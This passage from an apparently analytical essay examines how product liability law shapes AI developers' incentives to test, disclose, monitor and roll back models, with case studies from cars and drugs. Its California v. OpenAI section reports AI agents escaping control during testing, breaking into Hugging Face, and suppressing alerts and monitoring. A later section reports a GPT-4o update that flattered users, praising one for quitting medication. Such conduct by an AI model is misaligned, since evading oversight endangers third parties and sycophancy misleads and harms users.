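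The true story also supports the argument that liability discourages testing, perhaps more directly, because a careful carmaker ought to run crash tests. But Ford got into trouble because it found a weakness that was cheap to fix and sold the car unchanged. If Ford had never tested the car, Grimshaw's lawyers would still have had the burnt-out Pinto and their own experts, and they could have argued that selling a car without crash-testing it was reckless.

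Ford's tests also hurt it outside the courtroom. After three teenagers died in an Indiana crash, prosecutors charged the company with reckless homicide. The law professor Richard Epstein wrote that hostile pretrial publicity included claims about what those tests had shown. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980.

Schwartz also corrected the death toll. *Mother Jones* magazine had estimated in 1977 that at least 500 people had burned to death in Pintos, while federal investigators attributed 27 deaths to fires after rear-end collisions. The Pinto's overall death rate was about normal for a car its size, although its record for that kind of fire was worse than other cars'. The legend persisted, and a WardsAuto columnist repeated it when writing about Toyota's sudden-acceleration problems, then corrected himself after a Ford manager contacted him.

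Executives may be deterred more by what they believe about a case than by what happened in it. A manager who thinks that a cost-benefit memo lost Ford the case will tell engineers not to write one. A later case, against General Motors, fits that belief better. In 1973 Edward Ivey, a GM engineer, estimated that deaths in fuel fires cost the company about $2.40 for every car on the road. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury that had seen his memo awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The judge reduced that to $1.09 billion.

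### Mock jurors

In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested how jurors react to companies' cost-benefit analyses of safety. He gave almost 500 jury-eligible adults written scenarios in which a carmaker had sold cars with a faulty electrical design that led to four deaths a year. A safer design would have cost $16 million. Different participants read different versions. In one, the company had made no formal comparison of costs and benefits. In another, it had valued each life at $800,000, the amount courts had been awarding in compensation. In a third, it had used $3 million, the value that federal safety regulators used. At either value, the safer design would have cost more than the total value assigned to the lives it would save.

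In every version, most participants wanted to punish the company. Doing the analysis did not protect it, and awards tended to be larger when it had done one. They were larger still when the company had used the higher value, even though this meant giving more weight to its customers' lives. Viscusi's explanation is that jurors start from the company's figure and choose a higher one to make sure the company notices.

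These results are worrying, but they cover only companies that left a dangerous design in place. Viscusi did not compare a company that studied a danger and reduced it with one that never looked for it, which is the comparison that matters most to a developer planning its tests. His participants also decided alone after reading about a page of text, without hearing lawyers or deliberating with other jurors. In 2008 the Supreme Court declined to rely on a wider programme of mock-jury research in which Viscusi took part, because Exxon had helped to fund it.

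### Records as evidence of care

*Catastrophic Liability* argues that careful documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers because it lets them demonstrate that they took care. It cites research in the nuclear industry by Decker and Rauhut, who asked judges, attorneys and insurers about this and found that thorough records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its exposure to liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. OpenAI tried to use records in this way in *Raine*, where its defence relied on its published test results.

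Courts can also count a failure to test against a company. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held that asbestos manufacturers had to know what an expert would know and to test their products. A company is not excused because its competitors also skip the test. *Catastrophic Liability* cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner careless for not having a working radio receiver. Most tugs did not carry one, but the court reasoned that a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo at stake.

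Plaintiffs are already making arguments of this kind about AI. Complaints that Ramakrishnan cites allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week to launch before a Google product, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time. Another complaint alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board, knowing that the testing had been cut short. No court has ruled on these claims, but a developer's lawyers can see from them that cutting tests has its own risks, at least if employees objected in writing.

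The law is better at punishing a company for destroying records than for never creating them. A federal judge can tell jurors to assume that deleted files were unfavourable if the company deleted them to keep them from the other side. That sanction doesn't apply if engineers discussed a worrying result only by telephone, because there was no record to delete. A plaintiff can still argue that the developer should have run a particular test, but she has to know enough about frontier models to identify the test.

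A company can also keep plenty of records without learning much. *Catastrophic Liability* describes how people in Japan's nuclear industry complied with formal procedures before the 2011 Fukushima disaster while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". A developer could likewise run the same hundred benchmarks on every model and file the results, but never run the one test its engineers are worried about.

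### European rules on evidence

Europe's new product liability directive treats missing evidence differently. Victims in many European countries have had nothing like American discovery. Under Article 9, someone who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. Under one of the recitals, this can include new documents compiled from existing data. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present technical material in a form people can understand. The defendant can request evidence from the victim too, so a family that sues over a chatbot may have to hand over the rest of the user's conversations with it.

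Article 10 lets the court presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court also presumes causation. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove a defect, causation or both, the court presumes whatever she cannot prove, as long as she shows that it is likely. Under the recitals, someone suing over an AI system does not have to explain how the system's characteristics make her case hard to prove. The company can try to rebut all these presumptions.

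The first presumption penalizes developers that withhold test results but does little about those that never test. A court presumes a defect if a developer refuses to produce its results on medical questions, but a developer that never tested its model on them has nothing to produce. The other presumptions do more to address missing tests and records. The rule on mandatory safety requirements covers products that lack legally required logging, so a company gains less by ensuring that its system keeps no records. The rule on complex cases reduces the advantage of not testing more generally, because a victim who lacks evidence may still win, and a developer without test results has little evidence to rebut her claim.

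In the earlier example, skipping the study cost the developer $4 million because victims won one time in five. The directive does not provide for punitive damages, so suppose that studying and partly repairing the model costs $5.5 million. The study then becomes worthwhile once victims of an untested model win more than 27.5 per cent of the time, and a fairly small shift in the burden of proof would be enough to raise their success rate that far. National judges will have to decide what counts as "excessively difficult", so it will be years before anyone can tell whether the shift is that large.

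### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its agents' July break-in at another AI company, Hugging Face. The suit relies on public nuisance, the law against activities that unreasonably endanger the community at large, and on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which also covers misleading statements by businesses. It is not a product liability case, and no injured person is seeking compensation. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bonta wants an injunction, the company's profits from the conduct and $2,500 for each violation. At that rate, 80 incidents would come to only $200,000, but a million misled customers would come to $2.5 billion if the court counted each one as a separate violation.

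California Attorney General Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively and tested them without adequate containment. He also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it strictly controlled such tests, that it missed or ignored warning signs in the preceding weeks, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

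Much of the evidence in California's case against OpenAI comes from the company itself. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites two of the company's publications. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. In November, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A lawyer advising another developer could reasonably conclude that such reports are risky to publish.

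But Bonta also criticizes OpenAI for disclosing too little. He says the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and heavily redacted papers, and argues that its lack of transparency hides the true extent of the danger. A developer that had published nothing would still have faced Hugging Face's account of the break-in and a stronger accusation of secrecy.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what happened, citing technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. He said it was also cooperating with Bonta's office. The objection to being singled out has some merit. Four days earlier, nonprofit groups had sued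 OpenAI and four other developers under the same unfair-competition statute. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that several developers were investigating dozens and eventually thousands of similar events. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will find more of these events than one that does not, and so will look worse.

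The case is also difficult because the tests themselves caused the harm. Bonta objects that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while experimenting. Developers do this partly to learn what a model could do if someone stole it or got around its protections. They would learn less if they responded to the lawsuit by leaving the safeguards on, but they could isolate the tests better and learn just as much while endangering fewer people. A court order could require better isolation, whereas a penalty alone would leave the choice to the company.

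OpenAI published the October and November reports after Bonta had subpoenaed it, so the prospect of a lawsuit did not stop it from publishing then. Better evidence will come from whether OpenAI and its competitors keep publishing such reports now that a state has used them in court.

### Lawyers and breach reports

Cybersecurity already provides good evidence of how fear of litigation affects record-keeping. Companies that suffer a data breach usually hire outside specialists to find out how the intruder got in. Lawyers often run the investigation because customers may sue, and American law protects confidential communications with lawyers and material prepared for litigation.

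Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to cybersecurity breaches for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a final report, or not to recommend improvements, in case plaintiffs obtained the document. Lawyers also restricted who inside the company could learn the findings. As a result, the engineers responsible for preventing further breaches might never read an account of what had happened, and insurers could not find out which defences had failed.

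Court decisions have encouraged this caution by giving companies a reason to share investigation reports with fewer people. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report on a breach that had affected about 100 million Americans. The bank's lawyers had arranged the investigation, but the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees and several regulators, and the court counted this against keeping it confidential.

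This research is more relevant to frontier developers than the Pinto is, because it concerns how companies investigate failures in complicated software. But its evidence is mostly about what happens after an incident. Engineers need to test a model to build it, so lawyers can't easily take charge of every experiment. Lawyers are much more likely to take charge once a model has hurt someone, when other developers could learn the most from a written explanation. In a 2026 article, Schwarcz and Wolff draw on cybersecurity to question how much of AI safety can be left to liability or insurance.

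### Possible remedies

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer that loses a lawsuit pay extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the harm, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so. In the earlier example, damages against a developer that skipped the study would have to be a little more than twice as high to make the study worthwhile. If ignorance left victims with only a 5 per cent chance of winning, damages would have to be 8.5 times as high. Extra damages are therefore least effective where ignorance most reduces victims' chance of winning. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully correct the incentive to stay ignorant.

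For catastrophes, he suggests penalizing a developer that did not use a safety precaution that at least one comparable developer had used, if the precaution might have prevented the disaster. This would reward the leader for publishing its methods, because rivals would have to adopt them or risk the penalty. He would also consider making directors and officers personally liable in some of these cases, which might work even if the company went bankrupt.

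Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, proposes using tort law to make companies investigate what they have chosen not to know. She builds on Alexandra Lahav's proposal of a "knowledge remedy", under which a court could make a defendant pay for research into the harm. DuPont agreed to fund similar research in a 2005 settlement with residents of West Virginia and Ohio, who had sued over a chemical in their drinking water. The settlement paid for a health study of about 69,000 people and a panel of independent scientists. The panel linked the chemical to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer, and in 2017 DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims. The size of that payment explains why a company would rather not start such research voluntarily.

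Ramakrishnan's other main suggestion is extra damages for developers that do not hire competent, independent evaluators. An evaluator has less reason than the developer to avoid bad news but may still have some because, as he points out, many evaluation groups employ former staff of the leading developers and depend on those companies for access to models.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly selected some factories for a different system, in which auditors were assigned at random, earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted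 less. AI evaluators would probably test more honestly if a common fund paid them than if developers were only required to hire them.

Legislators could also protect safety reports from use in court. Since 1976 NASA has collected American pilots' confidential reports of mistakes, and the aviation regulator generally does not punish a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. But a victim may need the protected report to prove her case. If Merck's e-mails about Vioxx had been privileged, patients might never have learned what its scientists thought in 2000.

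Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose making investigations more confidential while requiring disclosure of specified technical evidence. In American plane crash lawsuits, plaintiffs already cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause, but they can use its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI would give plaintiffs the logs and test scores but protect engineers' written opinions about what went wrong. Engineers could then write candidly, but victims seeking punitive damages would find it harder to prove what the company knew.

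## Monitoring, updates and recall after release

Developers will learn more about a model once millions of people use it, however carefully they test it before release. American product liability law developed around goods that leave the maker's control when sold, so makers have fairly few duties after a sale. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and European legislators have written rules for such products.

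### Duties after the sale

Under section 10 of the 1998 *Restatement*, a seller is liable for failing to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would have warned. That depends on four conditions:

- the seller is aware of a serious danger in the product, or ought to be;
- it can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume they don't know of the risk;
- it can get a warning to them, and they can act on it;
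- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

*Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (Spier, 2011) reports that more than 30 states have adopted some version of this duty. Manufacturers dislike it because it has no obvious end. Henderson and Twerski, the main drafters of the *Restatement*, called it a "monster duty" (quoted in Law Journal Newsletters, 2003).

A golf-car accident shows how the conditions work. In 2006 Roderick Jenks fell off the back of a golf car at a New Hampshire racetrack and was seriously injured. The maker, Textron, had put a warning on the dashboard, where someone riding on the back would not see it. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone who died in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back. A company lawyer asked for details but apparently told nobody else at Textron. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway*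 (2012), the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire predicted that the state's highest court would accept the duty, and let the plaintiffs present this evidence. An AI developer whose legal department receives a letter about a dangerous chatbot could be in the same position.

The second and third conditions protect the many manufacturers that don't know where their old products are, but give little protection to the developer of a hosted model, which can message every user the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can post a notice on the download page, but it may not know who has copies, and people using apps built on the model will probably never see the notice.

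The law is less clear on how hard a developer must look for dangers. Courts have traditionally required drug companies to keep studying their products after sale, but according to a comment to section 10, constant monitoring is too burdensome for most other manufacturers. That reasoning is weak for hosted models, because the developer already has the logs. A court could sensibly treat frontier developers like drug companies, though it would then have to decide how many private conversations they should examine.

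The law on recalls is narrower. Section 11 makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if a government directive specifically requires a recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily and carries it out unreasonably. Bexis (2024), a defence lawyer writing under a pen name, collects decisions from more than 30 states that reject any wider duty. Courts worry that manufacturers would face enormous costs if they had to recall the older version of a product after every safer redesign. They also think regulators are better placed than juries to weigh those costs. The second reason is weaker for AI, since no American agency clearly has a general power to recall a dangerous chatbot.

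California law restricts these claims less than Bexis suggests. The state's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1223. Negligence* (2025), allows a jury to find a company negligent if it learned of a product's danger after the sale and did not recall or retrofit the product when a reasonable company would have. The decision Bexis cites is from 1993 and concerned an over-the-counter medicine whose risks the FDA was already studying. Many of the suits against OpenAI are in California.

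Section 11 may not help the developer of a hosted model much. It spares a company from having to retrieve goods it has already sold, but does not permit it to keep selling the same product. The developer arguably supplies its model afresh in every conversation, so a user injured in June can bring a claim over what it supplied in June, regardless of what it owed to earlier users.

### Later repairs as evidence

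A developer that fixes its model after an injury may worry that jurors will treat the fix as an admission of fault. In federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents a plaintiff from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The committee notes in the United States Code's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2010) give two reasons. The first is that a repair is not necessarily an admission of fault. The second, which the committee found more impressive, is that people should be free to make things safer without creating evidence against themselves.

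The plaintiff can still use the repair for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the defendant disputes it, showing that a safer design was feasible. If a developer tells the jury that nobody could have trained its chatbot to end a dangerous conversation, the plaintiff can therefore introduce evidence that the developer did so six months later. The developer can keep that evidence out by conceding that the change was feasible.

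Federal Rule of Evidence 407 limits the use of later safety measures to prove a defect, but since 1997 it has expressly covered only measures taken after the injury in the lawsuit. If a developer corrects a flaw in March and a user of an uncorrected copy is harmed in May, the rule does not stop her from using the correction to show that the old version was defective. This rarely matters with a hosted model, because a correction reaches every user at once. Corrections to open weights are harder to distribute, and everyone harmed later by an old copy could cite them. The developer would still be unwise to withhold a correction, since knowing of a flaw and saying nothing could support punitive damages.

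State courts do not all follow the federal rule. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974), a passenger injured when a vehicle plunged into a canyon blamed its aluminium gear box, and the jury heard that the manufacturer had switched to iron three years after the accident. The Supreme Court of California upheld his $700,000 award, holding that the state's ban on evidence of later improvements applied to negligence but not to strict liability. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would risk countless further lawsuits by leaving a dangerous product unimproved, merely to keep one improvement from a jury. Justice Clark dissented, arguing that carmakers change hundreds of things every year for reasons unrelated to safety, and that jurors who hear about just one change may give it far too much weight.

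FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code* (2025) shows that the statute still refers only to "negligence or culpable conduct". Texas follows the federal rule on repairs, but under the Texas Rules of Evidence's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect*, a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect can help prove the defect. A developer that e-mails its Texan customers about a flaw would therefore have reason to word the message carefully, although section 10 may require it to send one.

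### European rules for products under continuing control

A European manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably did not exist when it released the product. The European Parliament and Council removed that defence for defects caused by software, updates, related digital services or substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control. So a developer whose update makes a safe model dangerous cannot defend itself by showing that the model was safe at release. The recitals in the Council's published text add that a manufacturer that designs a product to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

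The directive does not require manufacturers to update their products. But if a product is unsafe because it lacks a security update that its manufacturer could have supplied, the manufacturer cannot argue that the problem arose after release. It also cannot reduce the damages it owes by blaming the hacker who exploited the weakness. If the manufacturer supplied the update and the owner did not install it, the manufacturer may escape liability for the missing update. An injured person who carelessly ignored an update may recover less.

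This gives open-weight developers only limited protection, even though they can post a correction and leave it to people who hold copies to install it. Most flaws in a model are already in its weights on the day of release, so the later-defect defence never covered them, and posting a better version doesn't fix the old one. The rule on missing updates matters more for safeguards that become outdated, such as a filter that stops every known jailbreak in January but almost none of those in use by December.

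European judges may hear evidence of recalls and updates, unlike jurors in American federal courts. Under the recitals, a recall should not create a presumption that the product was defective, and an update should not by itself lead a court to conclude that the earlier version was. The judge can give the correction some weight alongside other evidence. This seems a sensible compromise when a judge decides the case, because judges, unlike juries, must usually explain their decisions in writing. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after release, and a substantial modification restarts that period but a routine update doesn't.

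### The GM ignition switch and early-warning reports

General Motors sold the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a driver's knee could knock it out of position while the car was moving, shutting off the engine, power steering and airbags. GM's engineers knew about the stalling before the Cobalt went on sale in 2004, but classed it as an inconvenience to customers. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without giving it a new part number, which misled colleagues who later tried to work out why newer Cobalts had fewer of these accidents.

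Brooke Melton died in a Cobalt in Georgia in 2010, and her parents' lawsuit exposed the change. Their lawyer hired an engineer who took old and new switches apart and found that they differed. GM settled with the family in September 2013, reportedly for $5 million, and started a recall the following February that grew to 2.6 million cars. A compensation fund set up by GM accepted claims for 124 deaths.

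The GM case is a strong example of Sharkey's argument that lawsuits uncover hidden dangers. Yet fear of lawsuits had not made GM recall the cars in the preceding decade, when a recall would have saved the most lives. GM could settle claims from individual crashes for modest sums. The former prosecutor Anton Valukas, who investigated for the company in 2014, found that a police report linking the switch to the airbags had been in GM's files since 2007. He also found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want them to.

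Regulators had their own information. After tyre failures on Ford Explorers killed more than 200 people, Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000. The act requires carmakers to send the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, regular counts of death and injury claims, complaints and warranty repairs, so that it can spot defects early. NHTSA officials considered investigating the Cobalt's airbags in 2007 but decided against it.

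The evidence that these early-warning reports work is poor. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that carmakers had wide latitude in categorising incidents, and that NHTSA did little to check the data or analyse them properly. The same year, Honda agreed to pay $70 million in penalties after failing to report 1,729 death and injury claims and many warranty claims over eleven years. Public hearings and the threat of prosecution during the GM scandal probably did more than the reporting rules to raise American recalls to about 64 million vehicles in 2014, roughly double the previous record. The rules were by then more than a decade old. An AI regulator that collected counts of "harmful outputs" could easily have the same problems as NHTSA if it had nobody to read the conversations behind them.

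### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless cars are a closer comparison to hosted models because the operator records what each car does and can change the software in the whole fleet.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of GM. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had video of this within hours. Its staff played the video to officials the next day, but connection problems interrupted it in some meetings, and they did not mention the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later blamed poor leadership and bad judgment, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive anyone.

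Cruise had all the technical means it needed to discover the problem quickly, but California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the accident, largely because of how the company described what it had found. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software, paid federal regulators $1.5 million over its incomplete reports and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after putting more than $10 billion into it. The injured woman settled for $8 million to $12 million, according to press reports, so compensation was a small part of the episode's cost.

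Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has expanded more slowly. It began carrying volunteers in Phoenix in 2017 with a person behind the wheel, and opened a fully driverless service to the public there in 2020. It kept a waiting list in San Francisco until June 2024 and began offering the public driverless freeway rides only in November 2025.

Waymo's recalls resemble software updates with a public notice attached. In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other because their software misjudged how it would move while being towed at an odd angle. Waymo had corrected the whole fleet by mid-January and filed the recall in February. It recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 because they sometimes passed stopped school buses, but the school district in Austin, Texas, said it had recorded further violations after Waymo updated the software.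 Even so, according to Waymo's own published analyses, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Waymo can keep its cars off one type of road without closing the whole service, which is harder for a company with only one form of release. An AI developer could similarly disable a model's code execution for a week and leave everything else working. But Waymo also needs permits and the public's trust, so we can't infer much from its caution about the effect of liability.

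### When it pays to learn late

In *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, Ben-Shahar (2005) tries to explain why companies delay recalls, starting from the flood of claims that followed Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx. Suppose a chatbot has been on sale for a year when its developer privately learns of a 50 per cent chance that it causes psychiatric crises. If it does, past users' losses from these crises come to $100 million, and another year of sales would add $100 million in losses. Only 60 per cent of the crises are the chatbot's fault, and without a withdrawal only those victims win compensation. Society should want the chatbot withdrawn, because another year of sales is worth $20 million but would cause $30 million of expected harm (50 per cent of 60 per cent of $100 million).

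Withdrawing a product attracts lawyers and looks like an admission of fault, so Ben-Shahar assumes that everyone already injured then sues and wins, including people whose injuries the product did not cause. The table gives the developer's expected liability, with the $20 million subtracted if it keeps selling.

| Situation | Keep selling | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal leads every past victim to win | $40m | $50m |
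| Withdrawal does not affect past victims' claims | $40m | $30m |
| Every past victim wins, but there were a tenth as many past users | $13m | $5m |

In the first row, the developer keeps selling the chatbot. It also wouldn't pay for a study to settle the question, because if the news were bad, it would lose $100 million whether it withdrew the chatbot or kept selling it. The study would be worth $10 million to society, since half the time it would show that a useful product could stay on sale. So the developer does better by waiting until the danger becomes public.

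The second row shows Ben-Shahar's case for Rule 407. If past victims cannot cite the withdrawal as evidence, withdrawing the chatbot no longer hurts the developer, so the developer withdraws it. He admits that the publicity will still bring some extra suits. His model also gives a reason to doubt the majority's reasoning in *Ault*, because the developer in the first row does risk further lawsuits to avoid inviting suits from past victims. The assumption that every victim wins is extreme (Merck won most of its Vioxx trials), but a smaller rise in their chance of winning would also discourage withdrawal.

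The third row supports staged release. If a developer discovers a flaw while few people have used the model, disclosing it alerts few past victims to a possible claim and so adds little liability. Ben-Shahar shows that liability discourages disclosure more the longer a product has been on the market.

Spier's model concerns products that customers already own. For example, the owners of a heater might value keeping it at amounts spread evenly between $20 and $120. The maker then learns that each heater will cause its owner $80 of expected harm. The 60 per cent of owners who value the heater at less than $80 should stop using it, which would produce an average net gain of $18 per heater sold.

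Under strict liability, owners expect full compensation for any injury, so a warning alone gives them no reason to stop using their heaters. The maker has to buy the heaters back, and as the only buyer it offers too little. Its best price is $50, at which 30 per cent of owners sell and the maker saves $9 per heater originally sold. If contacting customers costs $12 per heater, the maker does nothing, although getting the right owners to stop would be worth $18 per heater.

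A duty to warn does better in the model. The maker pays for injuries only if it failed to give a warning that was worth its cost, so it gives the warning. Owners then bear their own losses, and those who value the heater at less than $80 stop using it. Spier acknowledges that courts would need to know a lot about customers and costs to apply this rule accurately. The rule also weakens the incentive to design a safe product if buyers can't judge safety before buying, because a maker that warns in time pays only for the warning.

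That last problem is serious for AI because buyers can rarely judge a model's safety. Spier also assumes that users suffer the harm themselves, so her results do not extend to criminal misuse.

The developer of a hosted model can switch it off without a buyback, but this can lead to the opposite error, withdrawing a model whose benefits exceed its harms. Suppose users value a model at $70 on average and pay $30, and it causes $60 of expected harm to each. A strictly liable developer avoids a loss of $30 per user by withdrawing it, but society loses $10 per user. Users' attachment to a model also varies widely, as OpenAI saw when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025. So many users complained that it restored the model for paying customers within days.

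### The GPT-4o rollback

A few months earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn a version of the same model, GPT-4o, for safety reasons. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model flatter users and approve of almost anything they proposed. In one widely shared exchange, the model praised a user for giving up medication. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

The company then published an unusually frank explanation. Its tests before launch had not measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because test scores were good and trial users liked the update. It thought a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the influences that limited flattery.

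If the update worsened a user's delusions on 26 April, Rule 407 would stop him from using the rollback in federal court to prove that the update was defective. In a California court, he could use it to support a strict liability claim but not a negligence claim, so jurors hearing both would have to consider it only for the first. Under the new European rules, a court could take a similar rollback into account without treating it as proof, and the developer could not argue that the model had been safe when it first launched.

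The explanation would hurt OpenAI more than the rollback because it revealed that testers had raised doubts before the launch, and Rule 407 does not exclude evidence of facts that existed before the injury. Several federal courts have also held that a company's investigation of an accident is not a remedial measure, so a plaintiff may be able to use the findings even if he cannot mention the repair. Adam Raine's parents would gain little from the explanation or the rollback, because he died two weeks before the update. The parental controls that OpenAI introduced that September might help them more, since they may be able to cite them under *Ault* to support their strict liability claims.

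The law therefore encourages a fast rollback, which limits how many people are harmed and gets some protection in court. A candid account of what went wrong gets much less protection, although other developers need that account more than they need to know about the rollback. If OpenAI had released the update as open weights, it could still have published the account, but people who liked the flattery could have kept the model.

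### Privacy and the limits of monitoring

A developer has to know what happens in users' conversations to find such problems early, and those conversations may include users' illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts. Data protection law, which the European directive leaves in force, requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. It also gives extra protection to health information. Some business customers insist that the developer keep no record of their requests, which leaves it with little to examine after an accident.

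Stored conversations can end up in unrelated lawsuits. In May 2025 a federal court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its obligation to keep new chats ended that September. A user who has followed such a case might reasonably prefer to run an open-weight model on his own laptop, where the developer can't monitor him but also can't warn him.

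Some monitoring is less intrusive, such as Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024. It uses a model to summarise conversations without identifying details and group them by subject, so that staff can study patterns without reading individual chats. A developer could use a tool like this to discover that long conversations often reinforce delusions, which is enough for a general warning under section 10, but the tool can't identify which user needs urgent help.

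That requires somebody or something to examine an identifiable person's messages. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it sent conversations about harming other people to human reviewers, who could alert the police if they saw an imminent threat. It said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, to respect users' privacy. A family whose son died might call that policy careless, but users who expected a police visit after every dark remark might stop confiding in the chatbot or move to one that keeps no records.

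A court could count this loss of privacy as part of the burden in the Hand formula. It could then more easily require automated checks for clear signs of danger than require staff to read ordinary conversations. It would be better to hold a developer responsible for alerts that its staff ignored, and for failing to install checks that careful competitors already use, than to treat it as knowing everything in its logs. A developer could avoid liability based on its logs by deleting them.

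## Measured effects of liability on product safety and innovation

Economists have studied how lawsuits affected the makers of cars, drugs, vaccines, small aircraft and medical devices. They mostly counted accidents, patents and new products, so their results are better evidence of how liability affects safety and innovation than of how it affects risk disclosure.

### Polinsky and Shavell's case against product liability

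*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that the costs of product liability often exceed its benefits. A company that hurts its customers loses sales, and regulators require many safety measures anyway. The safety benefit of lawsuits is therefore limited to precautions that a company would not otherwise have taken. Polinsky and Shavell expect few such precautions for widely sold products, because journalists and regulators watch those products closely.

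For every dollar that victims receive in lawsuits, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. Suppose a chatbot subscription costs $10 to provide and causes $1 of expected harm, and lawsuits add another $1 in legal costs. The price rises to $12, so a customer who values the service at $11.50 doesn't buy it, even though it would cost society only $11 without the lawsuits.

Polinsky and Shavell rely mainly on studies of three products during periods when liability grew quickly. One is DPT, a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus.

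| Product | Growth in liability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Makers' liability and defence costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | The fatal accident rate fell more slowly in 1970–89 than in 1950–69 |
| Cars | Litigation over car safety increased between 1950 and 1988 | No statistically detectable effect on deaths |
| DPT vaccine | Lawsuits rose from 2 a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87 | The vaccine stayed essentially the same |

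These are rough comparisons. The aircraft figures compare one period with another, and accident rates may have fallen more slowly after 1970 because manufacturers had already made the easiest improvements. In the car study, John Graham measured liability by counting cases in a legal database. A real effect may also be too small to see in national death rates. If defects caused 2 per cent of car deaths and lawsuits prevented a quarter of those, total deaths would fall by only 0.5 per cent.

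Graham also examined five safety problems in detail, including the Pinto's fuel tank. He concluded that liability was never necessary for the improvements that followed, but that it sometimes made them happen sooner. Polinsky and Shavell emphasise the first finding, but the second matters more for AI because fixing a chatbot six months earlier may spare many users harm.

### Goldberg and Zipursky's reply

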